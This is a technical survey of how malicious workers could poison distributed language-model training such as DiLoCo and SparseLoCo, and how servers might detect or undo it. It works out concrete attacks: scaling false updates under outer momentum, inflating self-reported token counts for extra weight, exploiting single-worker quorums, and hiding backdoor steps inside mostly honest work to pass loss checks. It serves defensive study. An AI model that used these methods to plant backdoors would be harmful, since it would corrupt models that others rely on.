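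These experiments come closest to misbehaviour in a test of lost messages, where each worker's message failed to arrive with a probability of up to 50%. Even at 50%, with different data on each worker, perplexity was only 2.1% worse than with perfect communication, although training became less stable. So a server could probably discard many suspicious messages without making the model much worse. But losing some messages also gives those that arrive a larger share of the update. If the server averages only what it receives, and a malicious worker always gets through while each of the other seven fails half the time, the malicious worker's share averages about a quarter.

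When a message was lost in these tests, the worker continued from its own parameters instead of the shared ones, so its next message would include the changes from both rounds. A server that rejects a faulty worker's message therefore also has to reset that worker to the shared model, or the worker's next message will include the rejected change.

Douillard and colleagues ran all of this on machines they controlled. They mention systems that run on volunteers' devices only as an example of a pool of machines that changes in size. The algorithm treats every message as honest.

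### One message under outer momentum

The following calculation uses DiLoCo's published settings but is not an experimental result. The two formulas in step 5 only add vectors and multiply them by constants, so we can track one message's contribution separately from the rest. Let u be the false message's contribution to the average, which is one eighth of the message when there are eight workers.

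In the round when the message arrives, v gains u, and the contribution to the model's movement is α(u + μu) = 0.7 × 1.9u = 1.33u. In the next round, 0.9u is left in v, and it moves the model by 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9u = 0.567u. Every later movement is 0.9 times the one before. The total is

1.33u + 0.567u / (1 − 0.9) = 7u

or, in general, αu/(1 − μ).

| Rounds after the message arrives | Movement in that round | Movement so far | Share of the total |
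|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33u | 1.33u | 19% |
| 1 | 0.57u | 1.90u | 27% |
| 5 | 0.37u | 3.65u | 52% |
| 10 | 0.22u | 5.02u | 72% |
| 20 | 0.08u | 6.31u | 90% |
| 40 | 0.01u | 6.92u | 99% |

So 81% of the movement comes after the first round. This share is μ², whatever the outer learning rate. (With ordinary momentum, where θ moves by αv, the first round would contribute only 0.7u and the total would still be 7u.)

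The message moves the model by about 17% of the message's length in the first round and 87.5% in total. Under federated averaging with eight workers, it would move the model once, by 12.5%. In model replacement, an attacker tries to turn the shared model into a backdoored model X. Against federated averaging, the attacker has to scale up θ − X by a factor of eight. Against DiLoCo, a factor of 8/7, or about 1.14, would eventually move the model the full distance to X if nothing opposed it. A limit on message length that allows for normal variation among honest workers might well let the smaller message through.

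The attacker has to wait for this, though. To reach X in a single round, it would have to scale its update by 8/1.33, or about six, and momentum would then carry the model to more than five times the intended distance. A backdoor might not survive that, and the damage to ordinary performance would probably reveal the attack.

The decay takes the same number of rounds at any H, so it lasts for more local steps when H is larger. Twenty rounds are 1,000 local steps at H = 50, 10,000 at H = 500, and 40,000 of the run's 64,000 steps at H = 2,000. If a developer raises H without lowering μ, each false message affects a longer stretch of training. A message sent in the last round has no time to build up, but honest workers also have no later rounds in which to correct it.

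### Whether momentum favours the attacker

Momentum amplifies honest messages as well. DiLoCo applies the same factor of seven to every worker's message, so each of the other seven workers also moves the model by 87.5% of the length of its message, and the malicious worker's share remains one eighth. Momentum also doesn't make a steady malicious push larger relative to honest noise over a long run, because each round's noise is eventually multiplied by seven too.

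If a false update raises the loss, honest workers compute their next gradients at the displaced model, and those gradients tend to point back towards lower loss. Momentum amplifies these corrections by the same factor of seven.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. It assumes that the false update displaces the model in one direction, that the server expels the attacker after that one message, and that in each later round the honest workers' average message points back and covers a fixed fraction of the displacement. The table gives the largest displacement in any round, as a percentage of the length of the false message, with eight workers and the settings above. The last column assumes that the server also restores the model's weights straight after the false round but leaves the momentum vector unchanged.

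| Honest correction per round | Largest displacement, nothing restored | Largest displacement, only weights restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 71% |
| 1% | 52% | 42% |
| 10% | 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 17% | 9% |

With a correction of 10%, the model drifts further away for three rounds and then turns back. It reaches its original path after about ten rounds, but by then the corrections have built up momentum, so it overshoots by about a third of the largest displacement before settling.

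Correction by honest workers therefore matters more than one would expect from the factor of seven. But restoring only the weights does little. At 10%, the displacement afterward reaches 18% of the message's length, slightly more than the 17% that the server had just undone.

Which row applies depends on the attack. Honest workers should strongly correct an update that ruins the model's predictions on ordinary text, because the error appears in every batch they train on. They may barely correct an edge-case backdoor, because they rarely see its trigger. The top rows are probably more accurate for these backdoors, though later training can still weaken them by accident.

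The simple model treats the loss as a smooth bowl along a single direction, but real corrections would vary between directions and over time. Measuring them would require two training runs that differ only by one false message, comparing the two models after each round. The tests with lost messages cannot measure these corrections, because a missing message adds nothing to the momentum vector.

### Larger models and fewer workers

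The 2023 models had at most 400 million parameters. Charles and colleagues later trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, mostly with H = 30. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, and used them to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. At both sizes, DiLoCo did better than data-parallel training, as the laws had predicted, with less than a hundredth of the communication.

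In these experiments the workers split a fixed amount of data, so adding workers did not increase the total compute. The table compares DiLoCo's loss with that of data-parallel training.

| Parameters | Two workers | Four workers | Eight workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

DiLoCo gets its best results with few workers, but having few workers is also worst for security. With two workers, a single malicious one supplies half of the updates, so no robust aggregation rule can help. With eight, a median can withstand three malicious workers.

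Adding workers raises the loss less as models grow, however. Going from two workers to eight raises it by 3.2% at 35 million parameters but by only 1.2% at 2.4 billion. A company with two data centres could run four workers in each, but this would do little against an intruder who controls a whole site, because protection against that threat depends on the number of separately controlled sites.

DiLoCo has not done well in every test. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tried it on nanochat, a small open-source system that covers the whole process of building a chatbot. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, their version was already worse than data-parallel training during pretraining, and the later phases did not close the gap. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper's own 5-billion-parameter models performed about as well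 as the data-parallel model after post-training, scoring higher on mathematics problems (35.4 against 23.8) and lower on a test of general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4). Neither comparison involved an attack, but the nanochat result is a reason not to count on later fine-tuning to repair damage from pretraining.

### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo reduces total traffic, but all the workers still send a full-sized message at the same moment. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, spreads the traffic out by dividing the model into fragments and synchronizing each at a different step. With 24 fragments and H = 24, the workers exchange one fragment at every step. They also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the server's result a few steps later. If the delay is short, this hardly affects the model's quality.

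A false message now arrives in pieces, which could help a defender a little. If an honest message has length R, spread evenly over 24 fragments, each fragment has a length of about R/√24, or 0.2R. With a limit of R on the whole message, an attacker could put all of that length into one fragment, making it about five times its normal length. Separate limits on each fragment would prevent this.

On the other hand, the server must accept or reject each fragment before it receives the rest of the message. An attack that depends on coordinated changes in several layers may look harmless in each fragment. If the server flags the tenth fragment as suspicious, the first nine are already in the shared model, and honest workers have been training from that model.

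### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all workers to stay in step, so one broken machine can hold up the whole run. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind announced in April 2026, lets each worker train at its own speed. A central server collects fragments from the workers that are ready, updates the shared copy and sends it out without waiting for the rest.

The team tested this by simulating hardware failures at the scale of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With eight decoupled workers, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 58% for data-parallel training that could drop and re-add machines. The resulting 5-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens, performed about equally well.

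Decoupled DiLoCo gives a worker a weight of zero when its machine fails and sends nothing. A malicious machine, however, sends a plausible update, and several features that make the system resilient to failures give that machine more than one eighth of the influence.

The first is the quorum, the minimum number of workers the server waits for, which was one in most of the experiments. In a test with two generations of chips, the server often updated a fragment using a single worker's message. If that worker is malicious, it controls the whole update, and no aggregation rule can help, since the median of one message is that message. The team normally adds a grace window, a short wait that lets more workers contribute, to improve model quality. The window brought the average score on image tasks back up from 25.7 to 37.0. For security, the server would also need to never update with fewer than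 a set number of messages. Waiting for all eight workers cut useful time from 100% to 84% in this test.

Weighting is another way to gain influence. The server weights each worker by

tokens × (tokens / steps)

where both numbers count what the worker has processed since its last update of that fragment. The workers report these numbers themselves. A worker that doubles its token count and leaves its step count alone gets four times the weight. Among eight otherwise equal workers, its share rises from 1/8 to 4/11, or 36%. If it triples the count, it gets 9/16, a majority. The server could catch crude exaggeration by comparing the reports with the known batch size and the speed of the hardware.

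The server also combines messages in a new way. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that different workers' pseudo-gradients are nearly perpendicular in most of the model. The plain average of eight perpendicular messages of length R has a length of R/√8, or about 0.35R. The paper's method, radial-directional averaging, averages the lengths and directions separately, then gives the result the average length, R. This makes every worker's contribution 2.8 times as large as under plain averaging, so the workers' shares stay equal.

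Radial-directional averaging gives partial protection against a single very long message. Suppose seven honest messages have length R, the malicious one has length 100R, and all eight are perpendicular to one another. Plain averaging would move the model by 12.5R in the attacker's direction and by R/8 in each honest one. Radial-directional averaging would move it by about 4.7R in each of the eight directions. The attacker no longer sets the direction of the update, but it makes the step more than 13 times too long, which could still ruin training. Clipping each message before averaging would prevent that. The team kept plain averaging for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, because they found it worked better there, so a long message has its full effect on that layer.

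These choices are reasonable inside one company, as in the four-region run that Douillard describes, where a chip is far more likely to crash than to be controlled by an attacker. Anyone who opened the same code to outside participants would first have to replace the quorum of one and the self-reported weights.

### Gossip instead of a server

Some researchers remove the central server. In gossip methods, each worker exchanges information with only a few others at a time, and changes spread through the network over several rounds. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage combines gossip with DiLoCo's infrequent communication. Workers mix their parameters in the background while they continue training, but they have to wait while they mix their gradients.

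A malicious worker has more influence on its partners here than it would on a server's average, because when two workers average with each other, each supplies half of the result instead of an eighth. The attack takes longer to affect the whole network, but Guo and colleagues showed that it can still reach workers with no direct link to the attacker.

With two exchanges, the attacker can also falsify two things, the parameters and the gradient. False parameters shift the partner's model directly. If the gradient exchange feeds an outer optimizer with momentum, as averaging does in DiLoCo, a false gradient also stays in the partner's momentum vector. Hewa Koneputugodage wants open-source projects to train on computers around the world, whose operators would have much less reason to trust each other than the operators of Google's four regions do.

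### What a rollback must restore

A server that discovers a false update can expel the worker and restore an earlier copy of the model, but that copy must include the momentum vector. If the server restores only the weights, momentum from the false round still moves the model by the remaining 5.67u calculated earlier. The same happens if a new run starts from the saved weights but keeps the old momentum vector.

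The server has to restore a checkpoint saved before the false message arrived. A checkpoint from five rounds after the attack contains the message in its weights and still has 59% of u in its momentum vector. If the server discovers the attack after 20 rounds at H = 500, it loses 10,000 local steps per worker, or 16% of the DiLoCo phase in the 2023 experiment.

Subtracting the false message afterwards would take less work. A server that kept the message can calculate its direct contribution exactly. After 20 rounds, that is 6.31u in the weights and 0.12u in the momentum vector. But honest workers will have been responding to the displaced model. In the example with a correction of 10% per round, the model returns to its original path after about ten rounds. Subtracting the full contribution at that point would push it almost as far off in the opposite direction as the false message alone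 would have. Subtraction works best in the first round or two, or for a backdoor that honest training has barely changed. It also requires the server to store individual messages, which is impossible in systems that compute only the sum.

A server with clean weights but no clean copy of the momentum vector can clear the vector instead. This removes the false contribution along with all the honest momentum. If honest messages kept the same length and direction, the model would normally move by seven times their average in each round. After a reset, it would move by only 1.33 times the average in the first round and 1.90 times in the second. Over all rounds after the reset, the shortfall would add up to about eight rounds of normal progress, a moderate and predictable loss.

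The workers also carry AdamW's running averages from round to round, and after an attack these contain gradients from the corrupted model. How much this matters depends on H, the number of local steps per round. Charles and colleagues used a setting at which the average of squared gradients keeps 99% of its old value at each step, so 74% of the old value remains after 30 steps but less than 1% after 500. When rounds are short, a careful rollback should also restore or reset the workers' optimizers.

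Decoupled DiLoCo makes it harder to identify a clean state, since workers are at different steps and some fragments are always in transit. If every worker saved its state on its own schedule, the saved copies might be inconsistent with each other, and finding a consistent set could mean going back to the start of training. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this with a coordinated snapshot. The server saves its parameters and outer optimizer state, then includes a marker in its normal messages. Each worker saves its own parameters and inner optimizer state when it receives the marker. The server also records messages that were still in transit. If the server took the checkpoint before the attack, it contains everything the momentum calculation requires.

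The server also keeps an event tape, a log of which workers contributed to each update, with what weights, and when each worker failed or recovered. The team uses it to repeat a run exactly. After an attack, an operator could use it to find every update that included the malicious worker, and so the latest safe checkpoint. The operator could resume from that checkpoint with the worker's weight set to zero, as the server already does for a broken machine. The honest workers would have to redo their training from that point, because their old messages came from models the attacker had influenced.

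Recovery procedures can spread the damage. When a worker returns after a long failure, Decoupled DiLoCo lets it copy another worker's current state. If that other worker is malicious, the returning worker starts with parameters and optimizer averages that the attacker chose. The server overwrites the parameters fragment by fragment over the next 24 steps or so, but it does not send out inner optimizer states. An operator who no longer trusts every site would need to restore returning workers from a verified checkpoint.

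## 2023 to 2026: comparing honest workers' updates in language-model training

A server can check one worker's message by comparing it with the other workers' messages. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all rely on this comparison. It only works if honest workers send similar messages, which they often don't in language-model training.

The usual measure of resemblance is cosine similarity,

cos(Δ₁, Δ₂) = Δ₁ · Δ₂ / (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖)

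which is 1 if two messages point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It ignores their lengths.

### How alike honest pseudo-gradients are

Douillard and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between eight workers' pseudo-gradients at H = 250, 500 and 1,000 local steps. The pseudo-gradients were more similar at larger H, although one might expect workers that train alone for longer to drift apart. This held whether the workers had the same kind of text or different kinds. Douillard and colleagues suggest that the workers all move in roughly the same direction and that the noise averages out over more steps.

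Pseudo-gradients were also much more similar when workers had shuffled text than when each worker had its own kind of text. The similarity hardly varied with shuffled text. With divided text it varied a lot, and it fell further when the number of workers went from four to eight. Late in training, as the learning rate approached zero, similarity rose for shuffled text, while for divided text only the variation increased. A defender who compares workers therefore has the best chance of spotting a malicious one with shuffled text near the end of a run, when a new backdoor would also be followed by the least training from honest workers.

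Douillard and colleagues plotted these similarities as curves and described only the trends in words, but another of their measurements allows a rough estimate. If n messages all have length R and every pair has cosine c, their average has length

‖Δ̄‖ = R √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

With divided text, the length of the average fell in proportion to 1/√n, as the formula gives for c = 0. If c were 0.2, going from four workers to 16 would shorten the average by only 21%, not by half. The honest messages were therefore probably close to perpendicular, as Decoupled DiLoCo also found in most of its model.

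In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the average of the workers' pseudo-gradients with the pseudo-gradient that a single worker would have produced from the whole batch. They ran 30 local steps with 2, 4, 8 or 16 workers, starting from checkpoints saved during ordinary training of a 416-million-parameter model. With AdamW, the average became less similar to the single worker's pseudo-gradient as the number of workers grew, and the similarity varied widely between weight matrices. Some workers' pseudo-gradients were also considerably closer to the average than others were.

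A repeat of the test used Muon, an optimizer whose steps change each weight matrix about equally strongly in every direction. With Muon, similarity fell more slowly as workers were added, and all eight workers' messages were about equally close to the average.

Horoi and colleagues measured the loss instead. With eight workers training a 178-million-parameter model, DiLoCo's final loss rose from 2.950 at H = 30 to 3.008 at H = 240. At H = 30, it rose from 2.869 with one worker to 3.355 with 128. They attribute both increases to interference, meaning that the workers' changes conflict and partly cancel when averaged, but they did not measure how similar the changes were.

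This does not necessarily contradict Douillard and colleagues, because workers can agree more with one another at larger H while their average moves further from the path it would have taken under constant synchronization. The ranges of H in the two papers also don't overlap. Horoi and colleagues divided a fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens among the workers, so each of the 128 workers had only two sequences per step. Some of the apparent interference may be noise from these small batches, and the same applies to Thérien and colleagues' tests with more workers.

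None of these papers measures how similarity changes as H increases from 1 to the hundreds, or reports how the length of an honest worker's message depends on H. None includes a malicious worker.

### Length, direction and spread

A simple calculation can fill part of this gap. Suppose that every local step contains a change of length 1 that is the same for all workers and steps, plus independent noise of length about 32 (σ² = 1,000). The first three result columns below assume that the workers have the same data. The last column adds a constant difference of length 2 to each worker's steps, in a direction specific to that worker.

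| H | Length of an honest message | Distance between two honest messages | Cosine, same data | Cosine, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 45 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 30 | 176 | 245 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 250 | 559 | 707 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 866 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 1,414 | 1,414 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The inputs are made up, but the results follow the trends that Douillard and colleagues measured. Similarity rises with H, and differences in data keep it low (in this example, it cannot exceed 0.20). Even as similarity rises, honest workers' messages get further apart in absolute distance. In real training, the shared change would shift direction as the model moved, so similarity would probably rise more slowly.

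A fixed limit on message length has to match H. In the table, a limit just high enough to admit honest messages at H = 500 would, at H = 30, admit false messages about five times as long as honest ones. Any fixed limit also becomes looser as the learning rate falls, because honest messages get shorter, and Thérien and colleagues reduced their learning rate to a tenth of its peak over a run. A server can instead compare each message's length with the median for that round, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) did in *Covenant-72B*.

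A limit based on the median update length can be strict only if honest workers' updates have similar lengths. Thérien and colleagues found that the length of AdamW's steps varied erratically between workers, while Muon's was almost constant. With Muon, a server can also calculate a maximum length. Ignoring weight decay and any rescaling of the learning rate η, one step on a weight matrix of rank r is about η√r long, so H steps can't add up to more than Hη√r.

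A server could check the direction of each message by measuring its cosine with the average of the other seven. If every honest pair has a cosine of 0.1, an honest worker scores 0.21. If that cosine is 0.02, it scores 0.05. Even 0.05 is enough to expose a worker that sends random numbers, because a random vector with a billion entries would typically score within about 0.00003 of zero.

An attacker who trains honestly and then adds a harmful change is harder to catch. If the harmful change is the same length as the honest one and perpendicular to everything else, a score of 0.21 falls to 0.15. The server can reject this message only if honest scores rarely fall that low. Thérien and colleagues' results suggest that a strict cut-off would be more practical with Muon than with AdamW.

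Adding up messages over several rounds should make honest workers look more alike. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025), each worker kept its own outer momentum and removed the largest entries from it after every round. Over the first 20 rounds, the workers' momentum vectors had an average cosine of at least 0.75 with the shared momentum. With eight equally similar workers, this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.5 between any two of them. This similarity supports keeping a running total for each worker, as in worker momentum. But 20 rounds at H = 15 cover only the very start of training, when all workers are probably learning much the same things.

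### Why a median over eight workers is a weak test

The median is taken separately for each parameter, so its strength depends on how much honest workers' values for that parameter vary. Suppose each honest value is 1, the change all honest workers share, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. Two honest messages then have a cosine similarity of 1/(1 + s²).

If three of the eight workers are malicious and send values below all the honest ones, the fourth and fifth lowest values are the two lowest honest ones. The median is the midpoint of these two, which is on average 0.83s below the honest mean. With one malicious worker, the median is on average 0.18s below it.

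| Cosine between honest messages | Noise, s | Shift caused by one malicious worker | Shift caused by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.53 | 2.5 |
| 0.02 | 7 | 1.2 | 5.8 |

When honest workers' messages are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.02, a single malicious worker can cause a shift of more than 1, and any shift that large outweighs what the honest workers agree on. The malicious worker can also choose the shift's direction separately for each parameter.

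Malicious workers can shift the median without sending extreme values. At a cosine of 0.02, three of them could send values one standard deviation below the honest mean in every parameter. Their messages would be slightly shorter than honest ones but would still shift the median by about 4.4. If the server instead capped every message at the honest length and took a plain average, three malicious workers could shift the result by only about 3.0. The median does worse here because it discards much of what the honest workers sent.

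Because honest workers' messages are nearly perpendicular to each other, collusion is easy to spot when attackers all send the same false message. Three identical false messages have a cosine of 1 with each other, while pairs of honest messages have a cosine near 0. To hide this, the attackers would have to add different noise to each message, which a single attacker doesn't need to do.

Horoi and colleagues tested other ways to combine pseudo-gradients, borrowed from research on merging finished models. One of them, TIES, first discards each worker's smallest values. For each parameter, it then takes a vote on the sign, weighted by size, and averages only the values with the winning sign. With no attacker and little discarded, this barely affected the loss (2.997, against 2.990 for plain averaging without outer momentum). But when two honest workers' pseudo-gradients have a cosine similarity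 of 0.02, they agree on the sign in only about 51% of parameters. The vote is then close to random, so a malicious worker that sends large values can decide it and exclude honest values from the average.

Iso-C, another rule tested, might be more useful to a defender. Any change to a weight matrix can be split into perpendicular components, each with a strength called a singular value. Iso-C averages the workers' messages and then sets all the strengths to their mean. Suppose 99 components have strength 1 and one false component has strength 50. Iso-C sets all 100 strengths to 1.49. It would do much less against a false message spread over all the components, and it would amplify a weak false component along with the weak honest ones.

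Horoi and colleagues added momentum to this rule and called the result IsoLoCo, which reached a loss of 2.889, compared with 2.950 for DiLoCo. A version that lowered the strong components without amplifying the weak ones reached 2.894, so a defender could probably avoid that amplification and keep nearly all of the improvement.

### Compressed messages and private buffers

Runs over the internet often compress messages as well as sending them rarely. SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues propose, has each worker send only the largest entries of its update and save the rest for later. The worker stores the unsent part in a private vector e, called the error-feedback buffer. After its H local steps, it computes

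e ← β e + Δ

m = Q(Top-k(e))

e ← e − m

The worker multiplies its old buffer by β = 0.95 and adds the new pseudo-gradient. Top-k then keeps the k entries largest in absolute value in every block of 4,096 parameters. Q rounds each of these to one of four values, which takes two bits. The worker sends the result, m, and subtracts it from the buffer. The new shared model is θ − α m̄, where m̄ is the average of the workers' messages.

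Lidin and colleagues used SparseLoCo at H = 30 to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Each worker sent 64 of every 4,096 entries in its update, and compression made its messages more than 146 times smaller. Compression need not harm the model. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests with 512 million parameters, eight workers and H = 15, SparseLoCo with 128 entries per block reached a loss of 2.70, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for ordinary data-parallel training.

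Compression leaves a defender few values to compare across workers. If two workers each picked 64 of 4,096 entries independently, they would have only one entry in common on average. With eight such workers, about 88% of entries would receive no value, and about 95% of the rest would receive a value from just one worker. A median that counted missing values as zero would be zero for almost every entry, so the model would hardly learn. A median of only the values sent would usually be a single worker's value, even if that worker was malicious.

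Real workers don't choose which entries to send independently of each other, since parameters that matter to one worker probably matter to others. Neither Sarfi and colleagues nor Lidin and colleagues report how much honest workers' choices overlap. More local steps (H) may increase the overlap, because the best share of entries to send rises with H, from about 3% at H = 15 to 25% at H = 100 in the tests with eight workers. At 25%, an average of two workers would send a value for each entry even if they chose independently.

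The server could make all messages cover the same parameters by choosing the entries itself, at random. This would also stop an attacker from choosing which parameters to change, but it would probably raise the loss substantially. When Sarfi and colleagues used randomly chosen entries instead of the largest ones, the loss at 128 entries per block rose from 2.70 to 2.98.

The buffer makes comparison harder still, because a message may reflect training from many earlier rounds. Suppose a parameter's pseudo-gradient is 0.1 in every round, and its buffer entry has to reach 1 to be among the largest 64. The worker sends nothing for that parameter for 13 rounds. In the 14th, the entry reaches 1.02, and the worker rounds and sends it. Another honest worker with the same data that joined ten rounds later has only 0.37 in its buffer and sends nothing. The server doesn't have either buffer, so it can't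 tell whether a worker accumulated an unusually large value over many rounds or made it up.

Rounding to two bits doesn't limit false values either. Each worker computes the four values from its own entries and sends them in a small table with its message, so an attacker can put any numbers in the table.

SparseLoCo removes one advantage that DiLoCo gives an attacker. The server keeps no outer momentum, because the workers' buffers serve a similar purpose. With eight workers and α = 1, a false message moves the model once, by an eighth of the message's length. Under DiLoCo's momentum, the same message would eventually move the model by 87.5% of its length. To replace the model, an attacker must therefore scale its message by a factor of eight again, which a limit on length can catch more easily. If the server expels the attacker, the attacker's buffer is removed too. Honest workers' buffers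 may still contain changes they computed on the corrupted model, so a full rollback has to restore or clear those as well.

### Workers that start from different models

In the methods described so far, all the workers in a round start from the same shared model. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each worker trains at its own speed, so a slow worker may send a change to a version of the model that the server has since updated several times.

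Suppose two honest workers have the same data and the same loss, ½x², and each takes ten exact gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The slow worker started when the shared parameter was 1.0 and sends a pseudo-gradient of 0.651. The fast worker started later, at 0.5, and sends 0.326, which is half as large. The directions can also differ. If the slow worker started at 0.2 and outer momentum then carried the parameter past the optimum to −0.1, where the fast worker started, their pseudo-gradients are 0.130 and −0.065. These have opposite signs, so a test that compares directions would show a disagreement even though both workers are honest.

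Differences in workers' speed also affect H, the number of local steps between messages. If one worker takes twice as many steps as another, its message is 1.4 to 2 times as long by the calculation behind the earlier table, depending on how much of it is noise. Dividing each message by its number of steps would therefore overcorrect when noise dominates, and it would also give workers a reason to lie about how many steps they took.

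The server could compare only workers that started from the same version of the model. But if eight workers are spread evenly over four versions, each version has only two workers, and when they disagree there is no majority to show which is wrong. Lidin and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having all the workers start each round from the same model and take the same number of local steps within a fixed window of 20 minutes.

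An asynchronous server needs at least its own record of which model version it sent to each worker. If workers report their own starting points, a malicious worker can claim to have started from whichever version makes its false message look most normal.

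## 2021 to 2026: checking an update by its effect or by recomputing it

A server can also check a worker's message without comparing it with other workers' messages, either by applying it to a copy of the model and measuring whether the loss falls, or by repeating the worker's training to see whether the result matches. More local steps probably make the loss test more reliable, but they make repeating a small part of the training less likely to catch a cheat.

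### Scoring a message by the loss

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, a system that decides which workers' messages to use and how much to pay for them. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain on which people earn tokens by supplying computing power, and anyone may join. A validator (a machine that scores the workers) tests a message Δ on a small sample of text D by computing

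score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

where L is the average loss. A positive score means that the message improved the model's predictions. The factor β makes this trial step smaller than the real one, because a single worker's message is noisier than an average of many. With larger trial steps, negative scores were more common and the ranking of workers became inconsistent.

Even so, the same worker's score varied a lot between rounds. The validator therefore ranks the workers it tests in each round and turns the ranks into long-term ratings with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games. In a simulation, a worker that trained on 800,000 tokens per round earned a clearly higher rating than one that trained on 400,000. A worker whose model was three rounds out of date soon fell behind.

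A worker could get a good score without training by copying another worker's message. Gauntlet therefore assigns each worker its own text for the round and scores the message on both that text and random text. An honest worker's message should help more on the assigned text, while a copied one should help about equally on both. The validator records which score was higher, keeps a running average of the results, and multiplies the worker's rating by that average.

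The 2025 run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. In its standard script, each worker sent one compressed gradient per round, computed on about 400,000 tokens, so H was 1. Lidin and colleagues then used Gauntlet at H = 30 for Covenant-72B. Each local step covered nearly as many tokens as before, about 393,000, but each message now covered 30 steps, or about 11.8 million tokens.

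### Why a longer round is easier to score

In a made-up example, each local step by an honest worker lowers the loss by 0.0001 on average, but noise changes the measured effect of each step by about 0.0003. At H = 1, about 37% of honest messages would have a negative score. At H = 30, the useful part adds up to 0.003 and independent noise to only about 0.0016, so the share falls to about 3%. At H = 500, practically no honest messages would have a negative score. Later steps in a round may help less than earlier ones, but noise should still cancel in this way as long as the steps are fairly independent.

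A validator could reach the same accuracy at H = 1 by averaging 30 scores for each worker, but it would have to run 30 times as many tests and accept or reject the first 29 messages on weaker evidence. In the 2025 run, the validator could test only five workers per round, while 15 messages went into each update, so at least ten were accepted because of their senders' earlier ratings. Longer rounds give a validator more time to test each message.

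A longer round makes it easier to see that a message is useful, but probably harder to check whose assigned text produced it. A Covenant-72B worker trained on 192 sequences per step, or 5,760 per round at H = 30. If the steps are of similar size, each sequence adds about as much to the message as it would at H = 1, but the noise from the other steps is about 5.5 times as large, so the extra improvement on any one assigned sequence is harder to pick out. A validator could compensate by testing 30 times as many assigned sequences.

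Neither paper measures how the scores change with H, the number of local steps. The simulation with 400,000 and 800,000 tokens comes closest, but it varied the amount of text used to compute a single gradient.

### What the loss score misses

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious worker may do harm that the scoring doesn't detect, or may send one bad message before its rating drops. A worker could earn a high rating honestly and then attack in a round when the validator doesn't test it. Limits on message length reduce the damage. The Covenant-72B system scaled messages relative to the median length and combined an average of 16.9 messages in each update, so one worker supplied about 6% of an update.

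An average of 24.4 workers submitted messages in each Covenant-72B round, so Gauntlet left out about three in ten. That share is weak evidence of how many workers were malicious, because the system deliberately kept spare workers and never used more than 20 messages at once.

Average loss is also a poor test for backdoors. If a trigger appears in one of every million sequences, and the backdoor raises the loss on those sequences by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.00001, a tenth of the change from one honest step in the example above. The validator's small sample would almost certainly not contain the trigger.

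The attacker still needs a good score, which it can get by doing most of the honest work. At H = 30, it could take 27 honest steps and three on backdoor data, which would lower its score by about 10%. Honest scores in the example vary by more than 50% from round to round, so this drop would not stand out. Gauntlet also gives higher ratings to workers that process extra text, so an attacker with more computing power could recover the lost score.

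In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how much a targeted attack changes a model's overall accuracy and loss. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-152, and a language model, Qwen3-4B, for 10,000 steps each. The attacker chose ten examples and, for each one, tampered with 100 steps to change the model's answer. All ten attacks succeeded on both models. The image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06% and its loss rose from 0.203 to 0.204, while the language model's accuracy rose by 0.024 percentage points. These are measurements of finished models, but a loss test on single messages would have the same difficulty detecting a targeted attack.

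Training across many sites has a similar weakness. *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one malicious participant could compromise a language model's safety training with an attack success rate of 80% and a detection rate of only 7%. Good benchmark results therefore don't show that a model trained by strangers is free of backdoors. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but a well-hidden backdoor would hardly have changed that score.

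### Recomputing one gradient

Recomputation asks whether a worker did the training it was supposed to do, whatever effect that training had. Gorbunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed such a system for workers that share gradients at every step and have no trusted server:

1. A public random seed determines each worker's batch, so everyone knows which data each worker should use.
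2. Each worker computes its gradient and publishes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the gradient does.
3. The workers average their gradients with a clipping rule that limits the effect of outliers.
4. They jointly generate a random number that nobody can predict. It selects one or more validators and a worker for each to check.
5. A validator repeats the selected worker's computation instead of computing its own next gradient.
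6. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the other workers repeat the computation too. They ban the accused worker if it cheated, or the validator if the accusation was false.

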